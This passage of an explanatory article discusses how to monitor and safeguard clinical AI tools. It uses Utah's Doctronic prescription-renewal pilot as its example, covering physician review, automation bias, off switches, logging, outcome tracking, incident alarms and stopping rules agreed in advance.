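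A hand-over fails if the system misses the problem or if nobody responds in time. When symptoms might be urgent, the system should give emergency advice first and then connect the patient to a person, so that a wait in the queue doesn't delay an ambulance.

Unnecessary escalations take up physicians' time, so there is pressure to reduce them. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's cofounder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might be reasonable, but a change that removes the nine unnecessary escalations could also remove some of the 19 good ones. The company should test the tuned system like any other new version.

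### Does a doctor in the loop make a system safe?

Clinician review can catch errors that a trained reader would notice, such as the wrong drug or an implausible diagnosis. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic AI pilot, and the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the program was already operating safely at the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision.

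That argument depends on doctors reliably rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice. The first Goh trial, from 2024, gave reason to doubt that they reliably accept good advice. Physicians randomly assigned to use GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt the researchers wrote. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but physicians in the NOHARM study still often left out GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions.

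Training might help physicians use such tools. In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave physicians 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Those who then had GPT-4o scored about 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4o therefore helped trained physicians, but because both groups had the training, the trial did not measure how much the training contributed.

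The same researchers then tested whether trained physicians would notice wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received only correct recommendations, and the other received deliberately wrong ones in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those fell by about 28 points. The physicians had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, so training alone does not prevent over-reliance. The trial was small, and few real products would be wrong half the time, but reviewers may do even worse when errors are rare because they have less reason to stay alert.

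Over-reliance also occurs in clinics. Clinicians at Penda's clinics in Kenya stopped only about two in five of the harmful recommendations from an early version of AI Consult.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose, using invented rates, that a system makes a severe error in 2% of 10,000 cases, or 200. A reviewer catches 60% of them, which leaves 80, but also changes some good advice for the worse, creating a severe error in 1% of the other 9,800 cases. That adds 98, so review only reduces the total from 200 to 178. A careful reviewer might do far better, but a hospital can't know without measuring both the errors its reviewers catch and the errors they introduce.

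Several safeguards help less than their number suggests if they share a weakness. Suppose a model, a fixed rule and a physician each miss 20% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of dangerous cases get past all three. But if all three rely on the same conversation, and one patient in ten never mentions the crucial symptom, at least 10% get through. In Utah, the reviewing physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. They could ask for more, and sometimes did, but they first had to notice that something was missing.

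Doctors' review of the AI's output is therefore worth testing like any other component. One method is to add known errors to the review queue, with software that prevents them from reaching patients. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is about 75%. If they also catch 30 real errors in the same month, there were probably about 40 in total, of which about ten got through. Reviewers do better with independent information, such as laboratory results, and enough time to use it. For a sample of cases, they should record their own decision before they see the AI's.

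### A way to switch the system off

An off switch limits the damage from a fault that the other safeguards miss, such as a bad model update. It helps only if someone notices the fault and someone on duty has the authority to use the switch. Staff also need another way to do the work while the system is off. For example, if a prescription renewal service stops overnight, patients may run out of their medicine.

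The team should be able to switch off one part of the system at a time. If the questions about blood thinners have a fault, those renewals should go to physicians, but the system should keep renewing allergy tablets. The team should practice this procedure before launch and time it.

Utah's agreement allows the state to end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it has no rule on when the state should do so. The dispute with the medical board had to be settled by argument because neither side had an agreed figure to cite.

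### What Utah saw before it launched the pilot

Doctronic based its proposal, which is part of the agreement, largely on a study comparing its AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1% of those cases. Both of Doctronic's founders co-authored the study.

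The study used real patients, so it is better evidence than a score on simulated ones. But it tested a different task, because urgent care involves working out what is wrong with the patient today. Renewing a prescription involves deciding whether a drug that suited the patient six months ago still does, and that may depend on a blood test or a hospital stay that the patient doesn't mention. A 99.2% match also shows only that the AI agreed with the clinicians, and both could have been wrong.

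State officials had doctors and pharmacists review the proposal and the drug list, and removed several riskier drugs before launch. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it learned of the agreement only afterwards.

The state's case for going ahead depends on what patients would do otherwise. The memorandum notes that a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber, and that busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and another that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. For someone who would otherwise stop taking a blood pressure drug, a quick renewal is probably safer than none. But the memorandum concedes that the comparison is incomplete. Pharmacists often know the patient, and past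 records matter most in long-term illness. No one knows how many of Doctronic's users would otherwise have gone without their medication. About three months after launch, the state acknowledged on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### How Utah plans to relax the review

The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
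|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Later accounts differ. Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare says that Phase 2 will check only 10% of cases. The drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class could mean more than 2,000 reviews before Phase 1 ends. That would be much safer than reviewing 250 patients in total, who might include only a few on blood thinners.

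Officials say the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before each step. The agreement names the measures but gives no pass marks. The Phase 1 measures are the share of requests the AI approves, how often it agrees with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, patient satisfaction, and speed. Reviewers also judge whether each renewal was clinically appropriate, and the company must report any harm it learns of. But no phase depends on a measured patient outcome. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

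### What the pilot has found so far

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed it. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommendations, the figure Doctronic cites publicly.

The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. A fair figure would also require second reviews of a sample of the cases where the first physician had agreed. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an outside evaluation, which Nonalgorithmic says relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

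A news investigation published more recent data in October. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, physicians raised a safety concern and both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If reviewers examined about 600 renewals, that is roughly 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4%. Doctronic reports no adverse events, which is encouraging, but physicians could correct the system's mistakes before the drug reached the patient.

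If physicians checked a random 5% of renewals in Phase 3, they would have a 51% chance (0.95¹³) of seeing none of the 13 cases. With a 10% sample, the chance would be 25%. The state might then receive a report showing no problems even though all 13 prescriptions had gone to the pharmacy.

After seven months, the pilot was still in Phase 1, and neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced a move to Phase 2 since. The caution is sensible, but it means the pilot has not yet tested the autonomous renewals that made it controversial. The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and could be extended once by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in November 2026.

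Meanwhile, the state has expanded the program. New uses include acne care and postpartum physical therapy (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

A stricter condition for leaving Phase 1 could be 300 consecutive renewals in each drug class with no potentially severe error. By the 3/n rule, that would put the upper bound on the rate of such errors at 1%. Two physicians from outside the company would review each renewal alongside the patient's laboratory results. Rarely prescribed drug classes would take longer to qualify, so patients who take those drugs would wait longer for automatic renewals.

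### What to log

When a patient comes to harm, investigators need to reconstruct what happened. For each conversation, the log should contain:

- the full exchange, with times, and any records the system retrieved
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the fixed rules
- the advice or action, and which rules fired
- any hand-over, who responded and how long it took
- what the clinician changed, and why
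- a protected identifier that allows later contact or a link to health records.

Utah requires Doctronic to log every decision point, which covers much of this. But the agreement also exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The patient's own doctor could therefore be unaware of a renewal even if the company has a complete log of it.

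### Which conversations a clinician should read

A random sample of all conversations contains few dangerous cases, so it is better to read many of the conversations that look risky and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose a service has 20,000 conversations a month, and software marks 1,000 as high-risk because they mention symptoms such as chest pain. Clinicians read 300 of these and find 12 severe errors, a rate of 4%. They also read 200 of the other 19,000 and find one severe error, a rate of 0.5%.

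estimated errors = (1,000 × 4%) + (19,000 × 0.5%) = 40 + 95 = 135

The overall rate is about 0.7%. Dividing the 13 errors by the 500 conversations would give 2.6%, which is nearly four times too high. The calculation also suggests that most errors are in conversations the software did not mark. However, that estimate is based on a single error, and the true number of errors in unmarked conversations could be anywhere from about two to 520, so the team should read more of them next month.

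Doctronic also uses a language model to review every conversation. This can help clinicians choose which conversations to read, but automated graders are poor at detecting missing information, so conversations that the model passes should still have a chance of being selected for clinician review.

Checking groups of patients separately also requires extra sampling. If errors affect 2% of most patients but 4% of a group that makes up 5% of users, the overall rate is 2.1%, too small a rise for anyone to notice. A random sample of 500 would include about 25 people from that group and, on average, one error among them. The team should read more conversations with people who use another language, are very old or have several illnesses, and should also compare hand-over rates and outcomes between groups.

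### Following patients afterwards

Patients can come to harm even after a conversation that looks faultless, so operators could track what happens to them afterwards. A triage service could count the people it told to stay at home who went to an emergency department within three days. A prescription renewal service could count hospital admissions with bleeding in the month after it renewed a blood thinner. Some of these events would have happened anyway, so operators need to compare the counts with those for similar patients, such as people who renewed through a clinic.

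Where health records aren't linked, someone has to contact patients to find out what happened to them. Penda's trial phoned patients and lacked outcome data for only about 1% of them. Phoning everyone is expensive, but a service could call all high-risk patients and a random sample of the rest. People who don't answer may be the ones in hospital, so the service should report how many it failed to reach.

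### Drift and model updates

Performance can drift after launch because patients, medical practice or the model change. A new guideline can make old advice wrong, and a flu season can bring a chatbot many patients with coughs, which were rare in testing. A service that opens to a new region may get patients who describe their symptoms differently.

Early signs appear in figures that can be collected without medical judgment, such as the share of conversations about each complaint, the hand-over rate and how often clinicians change the advice. A sudden fall in hand-overs could mean that the system has improved or that a rule has stopped working, so someone has to read the cases to find out which.

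The weekly run of fixed test cases can reveal a change in the model but not a change in the patients. To detect changes in the patients, the team has to keep adding recent cases. Before an update, the team can run the new version on last month's logged conversations and have clinicians compare the answers that differ. This works less well for long conversations than for single replies, because if the new version asks a different question, the patient's logged answer may no longer apply.

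The team can then release the update to 5% of users first. This would expose crashes and obvious mistakes while limiting how many people they affect, but it would not reveal a rise in rare harms. If a service normally has five severe events a week, 5% of its users would have one every four weeks on average, or one every two weeks if the rate doubled.

### Incident reports and the alarm

Some harms become known only when a patient, relative or clinician reports them. Utah requires Doctronic to give each user a way to complain to the state, and to pass on complaints and any adverse outcomes it learns of. Such reports catch problems that no check was designed to find. But a patient in hospital with a bleed may not connect it with a $4 prescription renewal three weeks earlier, and the hospital may not know that an AI was involved. Reporting to regulators is a separate legal duty and doesn't replace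 an internal count of harms.

To see how much under-reporting matters, suppose a service expects five severe events a week and sets an alarm at 11. If events are independent, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution, in which λ is the expected number:

P(11 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, summed from k = 0 to 10

With λ = 5, the probability of an alarm in any given week is 1.4%, so a false alarm occurs about once every 73 weeks. If the true rate doubles to ten events a week, the alarm sounds in 42% of weeks. The chance that it sounds at least once in four weeks is then 1 − 0.58⁴, or about 88%. The alarm takes 2.4 weeks on average to sound, and the fault causes about 12 extra severe events in that time.

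Now suppose that people report only a tenth of events. The expected count is 0.5 a week normally and 1 after the rate doubles. A count of 11 will practically never happen. The team could lower the alarm to three, which keeps the false-alarm rate the same, but it would still miss most of the rise:

| Events reported | Alarm at | False alarms | Doubled rate caught in a given week | Caught within four weeks |
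|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 1.4% of weeks | 42% | 88% |
| One in ten | 11 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
| One in ten | 3 | 1.4% of weeks | 8% | 28% |

Counting reports over longer periods makes an increase easier to detect, but delays detection. If a tenth of severe events are reported, the team would expect 13 reports in six months. With an alarm set at 22 reports, the team would detect a doubled rate about 81% of the time, after about 130 extra severe events.

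Improving reporting therefore helps more than improving the alarm. The service can ask every high-risk patient what happened, search hospital records where it has permission, and let staff report near misses without blame. It also has to raise the expected number of events as use grows, since twice as many patients will have about twice as many events even if the system is no worse.

### Stopping rules agreed in advance

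A company that is deciding whether to suspend its own product has a financial reason to wait for more data. Rules set before launch make that harder. The limits below are illustrations for a service with five expected severe events a week:

| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| A death or lasting injury that the system may have caused | Switches off the function involved that day and restarts it only after an outside review |
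| 11 or more severe events in a week | Has clinicians check all output before it reaches patients until someone finds the cause |
| The weekly test set shows a newly missed emergency | Restores the previous version |
| One patient group has twice the overall error rate, beyond what chance would explain | Sends that group's cases to clinicians |
| Outcomes are missing for more than 10% of high-risk patients | Stops any expansion and any reduction in review |

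The last rule prevents the team from treating missing data as good news. Someone outside the product team should have the authority to apply all five rules at any hour, including nights and weekends. Because the first rule assumes no expected deaths, it may sometimes stop a system that made no error. The harm from a wrong stop depends on the fallback, so a clinic with enough staff to take over for a week can set much stricter limits than one without.
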